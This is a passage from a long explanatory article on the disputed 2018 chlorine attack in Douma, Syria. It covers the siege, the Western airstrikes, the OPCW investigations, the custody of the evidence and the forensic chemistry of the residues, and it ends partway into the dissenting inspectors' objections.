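# The disputed 2018 chemical attack on Douma: the evidence, the leaked dissent and the state campaign against the findings

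## The attack on Douma and the bodies set up to investigate it

Douma is a city about ten kilometres north-east of Damascus. On the evening of 7 April 2018, in the eighth year of the Syrian civil war, 43 people died in one apartment building there during a government assault on the city. Opposition groups blamed a chemical attack by government forces. The Syrian government and its ally Russia denied there had been one and accused their opponents of faking it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague that implements the treaty banning these weapons, found in 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine, and in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped it. Papers by dissenting OPCW inspectors leaked between the two findings and gave the Syrian and Russian account its strongest support to date.

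### The siege and the evening of 7 April

Douma is in eastern Ghouta, a district of farms and working-class suburbs that joined the uprising against President Bashar al-Assad in 2011. Armed groups controlled the district by November 2012, and government forces surrounded it in April 2013, beginning a five-year siege. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, a panel that reports to the Human Rights Council, estimated in *The siege and recapture of eastern Ghouta* (2018) that at least 265,000 people were still living inside in early 2018. Residents had relied on smuggling tunnels for food until government forces closed many of them in February 2017. The main crossing for goods closed that September, and by November many residents were eating only one meal a day, of boiled corn or lentils.

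On 18 February 2018 the Syrian army and allied militias, with Russian air support, began a full-scale assault. More than 1,100 civilians had died by 11 March, according to initial reports. Families lived in basements for weeks. The armed groups shelled Damascus throughout, killing and maiming hundreds of civilians. The Commission found that all sides had committed war crimes. By 10 March government troops had cut the enclave into three parts. The groups holding two of them accepted evacuation deals on 21 and 24 March. That left only Douma, where the UN counted some 70,000 people under siege. Jaysh al-Islam ("Army of Islam"), a hard-line Salafi group with an estimated 10,000 fighters, controlled the city.

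Russian officers mediated between Jaysh al-Islam and the government, and on 1 April the two sides reached an agreement that would have let the fighters leave. It soon collapsed, on 5 April according to the Commission. The OPCW (2023), which had flight observations, put the end of the talks on 6 April, when intense airstrikes resumed after a lull of about ten days. Observers logged 28 take-offs that day by Mi-8/17 helicopters, a transport type that the Syrian air force also used to drop improvised "barrel bombs". The one-day difference matters little, because on either date the talks had failed and the bombardment had resumed before the evening of the attack.

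Bombs and shells fell on Douma throughout 7 April. Social media and the press carried reports of two chemical attacks, one at about 16:00 and the other at about 19:30. The dispute concerns the later one. Early reports put the number of dead at between 40 and 70 and variously identified the poison as chlorine, the nerve agent sarin, or both. Videos showed bodies on several floors of an apartment building and patients being treated in a hospital. The death toll remains uncertain. The Commission heard of at least 49 dead, and the British government spoke of up to 75. The firmest figure is 43, because the OPCW's investigators linked it to named individuals.

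Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the next morning. Its fighters could leave for northern Syria, or stay if they gave up their weapons, and the group would free its prisoners. People with knowledge of the talks told the OPCW's investigators that the pressure on civilians after the attack and a warning of heavier shelling did much to persuade the group's leaders. Syria and Russia have both argued that a chemical attack would have been futile. The city fell within hours of the deaths, and this military gain makes their argument hard to sustain, although it does not show who carried out the attack.

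Russian military officers, including the general who had led the talks, visited the apartment building on 9 April. That day, the Russian military's reconciliation centre in Syria announced that its representatives had found no trace of chemical weapons and no affected people in Douma. By 12 April, Russian military police were patrolling the city.

### The airstrikes

At about 4 a.m. Syrian time on 14 April (still 13 April in Washington), the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. According to *Department of Defense Press Briefing by Pentagon Chief Spokesperson Dana W. White* (2018), 76 hit a research centre at Barzah, in greater Damascus, and the other 29 hit a storage site and a bunker near Homs. When a reporter asked what evidence the government had, White cited "various intel", declined to describe it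 and said that officials were still assessing the details.

Britain published a legal case on the same day. The UK government's *Syria action* (2018) relied on humanitarian intervention, a contested doctrine under which a state may use force without Security Council approval to relieve extreme suffering. It set three conditions: convincing evidence of large-scale distress, no practicable alternative to force, and force limited to what is needed to relieve the suffering. To argue that there was no practicable alternative, it cited Russia's veto earlier that week of a resolution to create a new investigative body.

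The OPCW's inspectors entered Syria on 14 April, the day of the strikes, but security problems kept them out of Douma until 21 April, as the OPCW (2018) announced at the time. Three governments had therefore judged what happened and carried out a night of strikes a week before any inspector saw the building. They had their own intelligence and may have been right. But because they had already acted, the inspectors' finding would either vindicate or embarrass them, and sceptics could suspect pressure on the inspectors from the start.

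### Two buildings and two accounts

The inspectors numbered the sites of interest. Location 1 was the hospital, and they dropped Location 3 early on. Arguments about Douma refer repeatedly to the other two, Locations 2 and 4, which the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019) describes. At Location 2, the apartment building where the 43 people died, a yellow industrial gas cylinder lay on a rooftop terrace with its nozzle over a round hole in the concrete that opened into a room on the floor below. At Location 4, an apartment in an uninhabited building, a similar cylinder lay on a bed beneath a hole in the roof. Each cylinder measured about 1.4 metres by 0.4 metres.

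The OPCW eventually concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped both cylinders, and that the one at Location 2 burst and filled the building with chlorine. Syria and Russia say that armed groups and the Syria Civil Defence (the volunteer rescue service known as the White Helmets) faked the attack with Western support so that the world would blame the Syrian government. This account is known as the staging hypothesis.

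### How chlorine becomes a weapon

Any country may make, buy and store chlorine, which is used to disinfect drinking water and make plastics, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined in 2013, bans it as a weapon. Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds it in kinds and amounts that fit that use. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, covers chlorine even though it is not on the treaty's lists of chemicals that need special controls. In a later United Nations report of 2018, the Commission of Inquiry added that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, also forbids turning chlorine into a weapon.

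This makes an investigator's work harder. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so finding it in a bombed town comes close to proving a breach, but a chlorine cylinder found there might have come from a waterworks. To show that someone broke the treaty, an investigator must establish that the gas escaped there, that it harmed people or could have, and that somebody meant it to. Whether the cylinders fell from the air or were brought in by hand therefore matters as much as the chemistry, and so much of the Douma dispute is about dents, holes and flight paths.

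### Who asks whether, and who asks by whom

The OPCW divides the work between two teams. It set up the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) in 2014 to establish the facts behind allegations of the hostile use of toxic chemicals, "reportedly chlorine", in Syria (OPCW, 2018). The FFM decides whether a chemical attack took place, but not who carried it out. Finding who carried out an act is called attribution.

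Between 2015 and 2017 a separate body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, tried to establish who was behind the incidents in Syria in which the FFM had found chemical weapons. The Security Council created it unanimously on 7 August 2015, in a resolution that condemned the use of "any toxic chemical, such as chlorine, as a weapon" in Syria. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2020), later described its mandate as unique among UN and OPCW investigations of chemical weapons. According to Security Council Report's *January 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2017), a bulletin from an independent group that follows the Council, the mechanism held the Syrian government responsible for four attacks and the Islamic State for two.

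Russia had voted for the mechanism but turned against its methods once it began to blame the Syrian government. The sharpest dispute was over the town of Khan Shaykhun, where a chemical attack killed about 80 people in April 2017. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the site, had neglected the chain of custody and had relied on sources that lacked credibility. The first objection had some merit, because investigators who do not visit a site must depend on evidence that others bring them. The same objections were later raised about Douma.

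The Council had last renewed the mandate on 17 November 2016, for one year, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fact Sheet OPCW* (2017). Russia vetoed an extension on 24 October 2017, another on 16 November and a third, for only 30 days, on 17 November. In its report on the last vote, *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons*, UN News wrote that the mandate "expires today". The mandate therefore expired on 17 November 2017, although the OPCW's investigators, in a footnote to their 2023 report, placed the end of the mechanism in October.

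When people died in Douma less than five months later, the FFM could establish whether chemicals had killed them, but no international body had the job of establishing who was responsible. On 27 June 2018, the OPCW's member states gave the organisation itself the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) started work in June 2019. The IIT may investigate only incidents in which the FFM has found use or likely use of chemical weapons and on which the old mechanism reached no conclusion. It cannot convict anyone or formally rule that a state has broken the Convention.

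People who followed the case from a distance often missed this division. When the FFM published its final report in March 2019, the OPCW already had the power to assign blame, but the report named nobody. DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) explained that attribution was outside that team's mandate. The omission therefore didn't indicate whether the team doubted or believed that the Syrian government was responsible.

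### What the investigators had to prove, and how

Both teams worked to a standard of proof called reasonable grounds, which UN commissions of inquiry also use. For the FFM, this meant having reliable evidence that pointed to an attack and was consistent with the other information it had gathered. This standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, the test in a criminal court, so a finding can meet it while some questions stay open. An unexplained detail therefore does not by itself refute the OPCW's conclusion, which is also not equivalent to a criminal verdict.

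The value of a physical sample as evidence depends on its chain of custody, the record of who held it and when, from collection to analysis. In Douma, the FFM took samples with its own equipment and sealed them in front of Syrian officials. OPCW staff later opened them in the organisation's laboratory with a Syrian representative present. Witnesses handed over other samples, including biological ones. The inspectors could vouch for these only from the moment they received them, so the record of their earlier handling depends on the witnesses' accounts.

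Disinformation means false or misleading claims spread with intent to deceive. Intent separates it from honest error and dissent. The IIT wrote that some of the statements and purported analyses about Douma "appeared, at times, as attempts to spread disinformation", but it named no author in that passage. The distinction matters here because a government can use a sincere dissenter's paper in a dishonest campaign, and that use does not make the paper wrong.

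### Timeline

- **7 to 14 April 2018:** The attack, the surrender of Jaysh al-Islam and the Western airstrikes.
- **21 and 25 April 2018:** FFM inspectors visited Location 2 and then Location 4.
- **27 June 2018:** OPCW member states gave the organisation the task of attribution in Syria.
- **6 July 2018:** The FFM issued an interim report.
- **1 March 2019:** The FFM issued its final report.
- **May 2019:** The first internal paper by a dissenting inspector leaked.
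- **6 February 2020:** The OPCW released the results of an inquiry into possible breaches of confidentiality, according to the list of notices on its page *Douma*.
- **2021:** OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights over its repeated use of toxic gas, the first such sanction on any member, as the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported. In July Syria notified the OPCW of the destruction of the two cylinders.
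- **27 January 2023:** The IIT attributed the attack to the Syrian air force.
- **8 December 2024:** Opposition forces took Damascus, and Assad fled to Russia.
- **February 2025:** The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, met Syria's new leaders in Damascus.

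## Who controlled the site, the evidence and the question asked

Two groups with a stake in the outcome entered Location 2 before any inspector did. Rescuers from the Syria Civil Defence reached the building after nine on the night of the attack and left most of the dead there until about nine the next morning. They then laid the bodies in the street, doused them with water and took them to the hospital to prepare them for burial, according to witness statements in the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019). Russian officers toured the building on 9 April. Witnesses also told the FFM that nobody secured the building in the days after the attack, and that many people could reach the top floor and the cylinder. Each side could therefore accuse the other of altering the scene, and the inspectors could not rule this out.

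### Why it took fourteen days

Syria asked for an inspection on 10 April, the same day the OPCW proposed one, and Russia promised to help. The team of nine inspectors and two interpreters began entering Syria on 14 April, by which time half of the delay in reaching Location 2 had passed.

Security arrangements took up the next few days. The inspectors maintained that the host state had to protect them. Syrian and Russian representatives replied that Syria could guarantee their safety only together with the Russian military police. Under a deal of 16 April, Syrian forces would escort the team from its hotel to the last checkpoint, and Russian police would take over inside Douma. Syrian officials would accompany the inspectors at the sites, while the Russians would only guard them. The accused government and its ally thus controlled the inspectors' movements, though no other force held the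 city.

Syrian and Russian officials cited the danger from mines, unexploded munitions and "sleeper cells" of fighters, and residents were being evacuated along the same road. The UN security department's representative agreed with the officials. Then a UN security team scouting the hospital and Location 2 with Russian police met a hostile crowd and came under fire, and a hand grenade exploded at Location 2. Two people reportedly died, and a Russian soldier was hurt. The incident, which the OPCW's final report dates to 18 April in the body and 17 April in the timeline, stopped the first planned visit. On 19 April UN staff suggested that a smaller team might get into the hospital the next day, but the FFM had other priorities and did not pursue the suggestion. It entered Location 2 on 21 April and Location 4 on 25 April, eighteen days after the 7 April attack.

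The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, explained the obstacles differently in *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame*, which refers to "likely Russian and Syrian attempts to impede the investigations". Some facts fit that reading. Russian officers were able to walk through Location 2 twelve days before the inspectors could, and the Syrian army took a photographer on an organised tour of Douma on 20 April, the day before the FFM got in. But soldiers accept risks that an international agency will not, and the UN's assessment and the gunfire are hard to dismiss. The shooting adequately explains the last three or four days of delay. The published evidence does not show whether the danger during the earlier days of negotiation was real or a pretext, and the FFM itself accused nobody of stalling.

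At Location 2, the FFM got onto the terrace and into the apartment below it and the basement, but some other apartments it wanted to see were locked. The Syrian officials present said they had no authority to force them open. A 2013 Security Council resolution obliged Syria to give OPCW personnel "immediate and unfettered access" to any site they had grounds to think important. Witnesses had reported bodies in apartments on several floors, so the inspectors may have lost the chance to take samples in rooms where people died.

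### What had changed in the meantime

In *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*, a short article for the Arms Control Association, Alicia Sanders-Zakre wrote that the FFM had noted "evidence of tampering at the site". The FFM's own remarks were milder. It recorded the unsecured terrace and observed that, in one video from inside the building, someone seemed to have moved many of the victims into a single room. Rescuers move bodies for ordinary reasons, but investigators then can't rely on video of the bodies to establish where each person collapsed.

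In the room directly under the hole at Location 2, the inspectors found soot on the walls, a blackened ceiling and the ashes of a small fire. Russia later cited the blackening as a sign that a mortar or artillery shell had made the hole. The OPCW (2019) replied with the account of one witness, who said somebody had lit the fire after the attack to clear the room of the chemical. That may well be true, but it depends on a single witness because nobody guarded the room from the morning of 8 April onward.

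Inspectors also never examined any of the victims' bodies. On 26 April the OPCW asked Syria to help it exhume victims and take tissue samples. Syria replied on 4 May with a list of conditions, and the OPCW dropped the plan because so much time had passed. Syria later complained that exhumation needed judicial, religious and medical approval and that the OPCW had never followed up. The complaint has some merit, since the OPCW chose not to proceed.

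### The samples

The FFM collected 44 items at Location 2, including concrete, wood, a towel, a light bulb and swabs from the mouth of the cylinder. The OPCW's interim report (2018) lists one of these as a control and four as blanks. The control was debris from the street twenty metres west of the entrance, and the blanks were clean swabs and wipes that show whether the equipment itself is contaminated. The team took another 20 items at Location 4, and material from other sites and from witnesses brought the total to 129.

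Laboratories tested 44 of the 129 items in two rounds. The FFM said it had prioritised those most likely to provide evidence or to decay. It received the second set of results on 8 February 2019, three weeks before it published its final report. The report gives results for 16 of the items from Location 2, not including the control. This is a weakness because a control would help show how much of the chlorinated material found in the building reflected background levels in the neighbourhood.

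Syria and Russia made two complaints about the custody of the samples. One concerned material from witnesses. *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma*, an article on Al-Bab, a British website about Arab politics, reports that third parties had handed over 31 of the 43 biomedical samples. The FFM itself had collected only four of the 11 plasma samples in the final report. The complaint is fair, but it has little bearing on the chlorine finding, which the FFM based on objects it had gathered itself at Locations 2 and 4.

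Russia also complained that the OPCW had divided the samples in the Netherlands instead of Syria, and had given Syria its share only under pressure, six months after the FFM finished its work in Douma. The OPCW answered that the terms agreed with Syria entitled the government to a portion of each environmental sample but set no time or place for handing it over. It did not dispute the six-month figure, but according to the mission's timeline, the FFM delivered portions to Syria on 24 May 2018, three weeks after the team left Damascus. Unless Syria received another batch much later, the Russian figure is wrong.

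Custody of the environmental samples from Location 2 began only on 21 April, so the custody records don't cover what happened to the sampled materials, such as wood, in the two weeks before. The records neither support nor exclude the claim that someone planted traces in the building, and anyone who believes it has to argue from the chemistry and the timing.

### The loss of the cylinders

Syria kept the two cylinders, the most important objects in the case. On 26 April 2018 the OPCW asked the government to move them somewhere secure and let the FFM seal them. On 1 May a Syrian representative told the team leader that the government refused. Two days later Syria informed the OPCW that it had taken the cylinders to a "secure location" for its own investigation into who had used them. It later allowed the seals, and the FFM tagged and sealed both cylinders on 3 June, about six weeks after first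 seeing the one at Location 2. Syria never shared the outcome of its investigation with the OPCW, despite repeated requests.

Al-Bab's *Syria tells OPCW that Israel has destroyed the Douma cylinders* (2021) reports that Syria also did not let the cylinders leave the country for forensic examination. They stayed in sealed containers, which the OPCW told Syria not to open, move or alter without its written consent. An OPCW team inspected the cylinders in November 2020 and photographed one of them.

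On 9 July 2021 Syria reported that an Israeli missile attack on a military site called al-Nasiriyah 1 had destroyed both cylinders at 23:40 on 8 June. Israel denied involvement, according to Arms Control Association's *Chlorine Cylinders Destroyed by Air Strike in Syria*. The cylinders should not have been at the site, whoever attacked it. The OPCW had inspected them about 60 kilometres away, and Syria did not tell the organisation they had been moved until it announced their destruction, as a UN disarmament official explained in UN News' *Work still remains on destruction of Syria chemical weapons*.

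The OPCW replied within a week, in a letter of 15 July that asked for all relevant information about the movement of the cylinders and for any remains of them. It still had no answer by 8 December 2021, according to a briefing recorded in the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2021), which called the movement "unauthorized".

There is no proof that Syria deliberately destroyed the cylinders or exposed them to damage, but its conduct is hard to reconcile with its own account. If someone had carried the cylinders in by hand, the metal was the government's best evidence, and an independent laboratory might have confirmed this. Syria refused to let one test the cylinders, moved them against the instructions it had been given, and then did not explain how they were lost.

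The damage to the inquiry was limited. The IIT, which began work on Douma in January 2021, could no longer examine the cylinders, and it never entered the two buildings because Syria did not grant its requests. But it had the samples the FFM had taken from the cylinders and their surroundings, along with the FFM's measurements and photographs. The FFM's few days of fieldwork in April and May 2018 became the physical basis for all the OPCW's later conclusions about Douma, including the attribution.

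### A question with limits

The FFM worked under terms of reference that the OPCW had agreed with Syria in an exchange of letters, and Syria could influence where it went. On 20 April Syria formally requested a visit to a warehouse that it suspected of holding materials for rebel chemical weapons. The FFM inspected the warehouse and a second suspect facility, which took up two of the five days it spent at sites in Douma. Both had been used mostly to make explosives, and the inspectors found no sign of chemical weapons production.

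The FFM issued its interim report on 6 July 2018, and the drafting caused a bitter internal quarrel. The sparse published text reported that laboratories had found no nerve agents but had detected "various chlorinated organic chemicals" at both locations, and that work to establish the significance of these results was "ongoing". Chlorine can leave such compounds behind, but so can other substances. Many readers missed the difference between finding these compounds and finding chlorine. The Russian state news agency TASS reported that the mission had "found chlorine", and News Sniffer (2018), a site that tracks changes to news articles, preserved a correction of 23 July in which an outlet admitted that it had summarised the findings inaccurately.

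The final report of 1 March 2019 went further, with a different degree of confidence for each claim.

| Claim | The FFM's wording |
|---|---|
| Somebody used a toxic chemical as a weapon | "reasonable grounds" |
| The chemical was chlorine gas | "likely" |
| The cylinders were the source | "possible" |
| The Location 2 cylinder made the hole beneath it | the damage is "consistent with" this |
| A specific chemical caused the victims' symptoms | not currently possible to say |

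The FFM applied "reasonable grounds" to its conclusion as a whole. The main text uses "likely" and "possible" as ordinary words, without defining them. The FFM stated without qualification that the chemical contained reactive chlorine, a group of substances that includes chlorine gas and the active ingredient of bleach. It was more careful about chlorine gas, which breaks down too quickly to be expected in samples two weeks later.

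An investigator can be surer that there was a chemical attack than that the gas came out of the cylinders, because the first claim is broader and the evidence for it can be stronger. A coroner, similarly, may be confident of a shooting without having matched the gun. In practice, though, the FFM identified no other source at either location, so doubt about the cylinders also casts doubt on the main conclusion.

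*Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a paper by critics, overstated its case in claiming that the FFM had attributed everything to a chemical attack "without considering any competing explanation". The FFM weighed other gases and bleach as sources of the residues, and it considered whether an explosion had caused the hole at Location 2. It also reported that some hospital staff blamed the patients' breathing trouble on smoke and dust. The critics had better grounds for objecting that the FFM had merged all its interviews into one summary without analysing the contradictions. The FFM reported that some witnesses saw up to 50 bodies in the hospital and others saw none, but it did not say whom it believed. It also did not discuss the staging hypothesis as such.

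### Describing an impact without saying who caused it

The FFM's outside experts worked backwards from the holes, dents and bent metal to calculate which forces, speeds and paths could have produced them. This method requires no assumption about an aircraft. The FFM could therefore write that the cylinder at Location 4 had passed through the ceiling, struck the floor at a lower speed and ended up on the bed, without saying whether an aircraft had dropped it. When Russia argued that both cylinders had more probably been placed by hand, the OPCW replied in May 2019 that the report did not refer to an air drop or elaborate on manual placement, and that such information lay outside the FFM's mandate.

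This line was hard to maintain. A finding that a cylinder came through a roof rules out the idea that people carried it to the bed, whatever the investigators' mandate. In its interim report, the FFM had listed "how the cylinders arrived at their respective locations" among the questions it was working on. The answer "from the air" does not strictly identify who was responsible, but in Syria it came close because, as Sanders-Zakre pointed out, the government had aircraft and non-state groups did not. That is probably why the OPCW became so careful.

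The OPCW did not apply the rule against attribution evenly, though. When the engineering assessment leaked, the Director-General said it "pointed at possible attribution" and was therefore outside the FFM's remit, in a statement reproduced by Al-Bab (2019). If a judgement that people placed the cylinders by hand points to a culprit, so does a judgement that the cylinders crashed through concrete, yet the OPCW excluded the first and published the second. It may have had good technical reasons for that choice, but the mandate was a poor reason to give, and citing it made a scientific disagreement look like evasion on procedural grounds.

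The caution protected the chemical finding. In its comments of April 2019, Russia said that it did not challenge the possible presence of chlorine on the cylinders. It would have been less likely to concede even that if the report had also accused the Syrian air force. But the caution did harm on the question of how the cylinders were delivered. Russia had asked from what height the experts thought the cylinders fell, and argued that a drop from a helicopter's normal altitude would have caused far more damage. The OPCW answered that the FFM did not comment on the altitude of aircraft. It did not publish a substantive reply until the IIT's report of January 2023, so the engineering assessment and the Russian calculations went largely unanswered on this point for almost four years.

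## What the chemical residues show

The chemical case, like the ballistic one, took its present form only in 2023. In 2019 the FFM reported that reactive chlorine had left traces on materials at Locations 2 and 4 and that the source was "likely" chlorine gas, but its laboratory results did not rule out bleach. The IIT later gave the data to a chemist who had not worked on Douma before, sent two more samples for analysis and concluded that chlorine gas had been present at both locations. The published evidence supports that conclusion, more strongly for Location 4, where nobody died, than for the room under the cylinder at Location 2.

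### What chlorine leaves behind

Chlorine gas reacts with so many substances that none of it remains in the open after a few hours. It reacts with moisture to form hydrochloric acid and hypochlorous acid, and sunlight also breaks it down. Inspectors who arrive two weeks later have to look for its effects on other materials. When chlorine reacts with wood, paint or cloth, some of its atoms bond to organic molecules in the material, and the resulting chlorinated compounds can last for a long time.

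An annex to the leaked first draft of the FFM's interim report, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), explains how the team chose what to sample. The team gave priority to untreated pine because it contains alpha-pinene, an oily compound that takes up chlorine and had been a key marker in an earlier chlorine investigation. The team also wanted metal, which chlorine corrodes, and control samples from places the gas had not reached. Controls matter more for chlorine than for sarin because many chlorinated compounds are normally present in the environment, whereas sarin breaks down into substances with a chemical bond that almost never occurs in nature.

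### How far the FFM got in 2019

The FFM relied mainly on two markers in wood. Bornyl chloride forms when hydrogen chloride reacts with alpha-pinene. Trichlorophenol forms when three chlorine atoms attach to phenol, which wood releases as it decomposes. Laboratories found trichlorophenol in every wood sample they analysed and bornyl chloride in two, one from each location.

The team then tried to rule out other chemicals. Two other toxic gases, phosgene and cyanogen chloride, break down to hydrogen chloride and so might have produced the bornyl chloride. But hydrogen chloride does not chlorinate phenol, so neither gas alone explains the trichlorophenol. Bleach was harder to rule out because its main ingredient, sodium hypochlorite, does turn phenol into trichlorophenol, as the OPCW acknowledged in the final report. The FFM's only evidence against bleach was that inspectors saw no bleach marks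 or discolouration at the sites. They also saw corrosion on the chandelier, bedside lamps, pipes and drawer handles at Location 4, but could not tell whether the corrosion at Location 2 had a natural cause.

The last step of the argument was the weakest. The FFM reasoned that both places had been in contact with either chlorine gas or hypochlorous acid. Because the gas turns into hypochlorous acid when it meets water, the FFM concluded that the gas had probably come first. But hypochlorous acid and the hypochlorite in bleach readily convert into each other, as a footnote in the same report indicates, so this step does not distinguish gas from bleach. The FFM's evidence could hardly support a conclusion stronger than "likely".

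### The fourth chlorine atom

The IIT's chemist used the phenols to distinguish chlorine gas from bleach. A phenol ring has five places where a chlorine atom can attach, and the atoms are added one at a time. Each one draws electrons away from the ring, and the next atom needs those electrons to attach, so a ring that already has three reacts very poorly. Bleach can add three, making trichlorophenol. According to the OPCW's 2023 report, adding a fourth to make tetrachlorophenol requires chlorine gas, which is much more reactive than bleach, and a large amount of it.

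At Location 2, the chlorophenols found nearer the cylinder had more chlorine atoms. Concrete debris from the street contained only mono- and dichlorophenol. Concrete from the edge of the hole, in front of the cylinder's nozzle, contained trichlorophenol, and a piece from the room below contained trichlorophenol and tetrachlorophenol. A supporting study for the IIT found no reportable amount of any chlorinated phenol in the control sample from 20 metres west of the entrance, for which the FFM had published no result. Two computer models of the gas flow matched this pattern, with the highest concentration directly under the cylinder and a cloud that sank through the building and leaked into the street.

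A third party, not the inspectors, collected the piece of concrete with the tetrachlorophenol on 8 April 2018. The IIT says it reconstructed the chain of custody from that day until 24 July, when a laboratory first analysed the piece. The early date helps because it precedes the visit by Russian officers, but opposition forces still held the city then. This is the only sample from Location 2, where people died, in which the IIT reported tetrachlorophenol. Readers who distrust the witnesses can therefore discount the best marker from that site. According to the sample list in the leaked papers, the FFM took its own lump of concrete from the floor of the same room, but neither its final report nor the IIT's account of the chemistry gives a result for it.

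At Location 4, the inspectors themselves took a pillow cover from the bed and paint chips from the wall behind it, and one laboratory found tetrachlorophenol in both. Chlorine gas dissolves into fatty materials such as dried paint and synthetic fabric, while the hypochlorite in bleach tends to stay in water. The chemist added that soaking the bedding in strong bleach would probably have washed out most of the chlorinated phenols, because they dissolve in such an alkaline liquid. A second laboratory tested the same two items and did not identify tetrachlorophenol in either, but reported traces of unspecified chlorine-containing organic chemicals in the paint. The inspectors' custody of these items is sound, but only one laboratory identified tetrachlorophenol in them.

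### Conifer wood and a copper wire

Finding bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol together is stronger evidence of chlorine gas than finding either alone. Bleach can produce trichlorophenol and hydrogen chloride can produce bornyl chloride, but neither can produce both. Chlorine gas produces both because it forms both of the acids involved when it meets moisture. The FFM had the results it needed to draw this inference in 2019 but did not. The OPCW drew it four years later, and wrote that chlorine gas is the only chemical that would produce the pair on its own.

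Both compounds were present in the damp slat of conifer wood under the cylinder at Location 4 and in a wooden support for a water tank in the basement of Location 2. Bornyl chloride, which both laboratories identified in the slat, is the only chlorinated organic marker in the FFM's published tables that they both reported in the same sample.

One laboratory then tested how heavily each piece of wood had been exposed. It treated parts of the samples with concentrated chlorine again and measured how much more trichlorophenol formed. Wood already exposed to a lot of chlorine has little unreacted material left, so the second exposure should produce less. Trichlorophenol rose five-fold in the heavily exposed samples and up to 100-fold in the lightly exposed ones. The heavily exposed samples included the slat from Location 4 and two samples from floor height at Location 2, one from the room under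 the cylinder and one from a partition in the basement. Wood from about two metres up, on the kitchen door and the tank support, had been exposed to much less chlorine.

A gas 2.5 times as heavy as air should behave this way, but spilled liquid also ends up on the floor, so the difference in height does not by itself exclude bleach. The custody of the timber from the room under the cylinder is also unclear. The IIT says the FFM collected it, but the tables in the FFM's final report list it among the samples that witnesses handed over.

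The inspectors did collect a bare electrical wire that hung from the ceiling of that room, its copper covered in a green patina, a thin layer of corrosion. The FFM stored the wire without analysing it, and the IIT sent it to a forensic laboratory that specialises in such layers. The structure and composition of the patina matched copper exposed to chlorine gas and did not match natural corrosion or the effect of salt. That answers the doubt about corrosion at Location 2 the FFM had left open. The published comparison does not mention copper exposed to bleach, so the wire is stronger evidence against an innocent cause of the corrosion than against a deliberate one.

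The first draft noted that the central staircase does not reach the basement and that a lethal amount of gas would almost certainly have had to come in from outside. The basement's narrow windows open just above the pavement, and the IIT considered a high concentration there perfectly plausible. Wood from the basement carried chlorine markers, but wipes and swabs from a bicycle, an electric socket and a lavatory pipe did not, and neither did the water in the tank. The IIT wrote that the data from the two sites contained no outliers, but it did not discuss these four results. It should have mentioned them, although they are weak evidence against gas because bare surfaces are a poorer place to look than wood.

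### Wood preservative and pesticide

Some pesticides contain chlorinated phenols, so the residues could have an innocent source. One is pentachlorophenol, a phenol with chlorine atoms in all five available positions, which has been used to protect outdoor wood such as utility poles from fungus. It contains 5 to 10 per cent tetrachlorophenol, which has four chlorine atoms, as an impurity. If someone had treated wood in Douma with it years before, finding tetrachlorophenol would not prove that a chemical attack took place.

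The IIT answered that the preservative's main ingredient, pentachlorophenol, was missing. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol, an impurity in the product, at both locations, but no pentachlorophenol. The chemist knew of no environmental process that converts one into the other, and of no aerobic microbe that would consume the pentachlorophenol and leave the impurity. Regulators have also banned indoor use of the product because of its toxic contaminants, and a wood preservative would be unexpected on a pillow cover. The clean control sample counts against general contamination of the neighbourhood, though it is only one sample.

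Concrete dust from the tunnel leading to the hospital, about 200 metres from Location 2, contained trichlorophenol, tetrachlorophenol, three insecticides and a weedkiller, according to the OPCW's final report. No cylinder fell there, and the IIT's chemistry section does not discuss the result. Because the insecticides were absent at Location 2, the FFM ruled out a link between those products and the deaths. It otherwise found nothing relevant in the tunnel. If tetrachlorophenol is a sign of chlorine gas in a bedroom, its presence in the tunnel needs an explanation too. Rescuers had laid victims in the tunnel, and the inspectors chose sampling points where videos showed bodies, so the dead may have carried the compound in on their clothes. It may also have come from a pesticide. The FFM took a control sample at another pillar in the tunnel that might have helped to decide this, but its final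 report gives no result for it.

| Finding | Chlorine gas | Bleach | Wood preservative or pesticide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trichlorophenol in wood and concrete | Fits | Fits | Possible, but absent from the control |
| Tetrachlorophenol without pentachlorophenol | Fits, at high concentration | No documented route | Poor fit |
| Bornyl chloride with trichlorophenol in conifer wood | Fits | Explains only the trichlorophenol | Does not explain the bornyl chloride |
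| Weaker chlorination in the street, none in the control | Fits | Needs careful, graded application | Poor fit |
| Patina on the copper wire | Fits | No published comparison | No explanation |
| Tetrachlorophenol in the hospital tunnel | Only if gas or contaminated bodies reached it | No documented route | Possible |

### The trace-level objection

The dissenting inspectors raised a different problem, the amount of residue. In their first draft, they named six substances that might have left the residues, including chlorine gas, phosgene and sodium hypochlorite, and said the team had not identified the actual chemical. A revised draft of the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) made much stronger claims, referring to "high levels" of chlorinated compounds and giving the two cylinders as the likely source.

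An author of the first draft objected by email on 22 June 2018, writing that the laboratories had mostly measured the compounds in parts per billion (one part per billion is a gram in a thousand tonnes), sometimes only one or two, according to the transcript *Leaked OPCW email* on the wiki A Closer Look on Syria. The news article *OPCW Accused of Manipulating Syrian Chemical Attack Report* reports that the same author thought it "disingenuous" to single out chlorine gas from the list of candidates.

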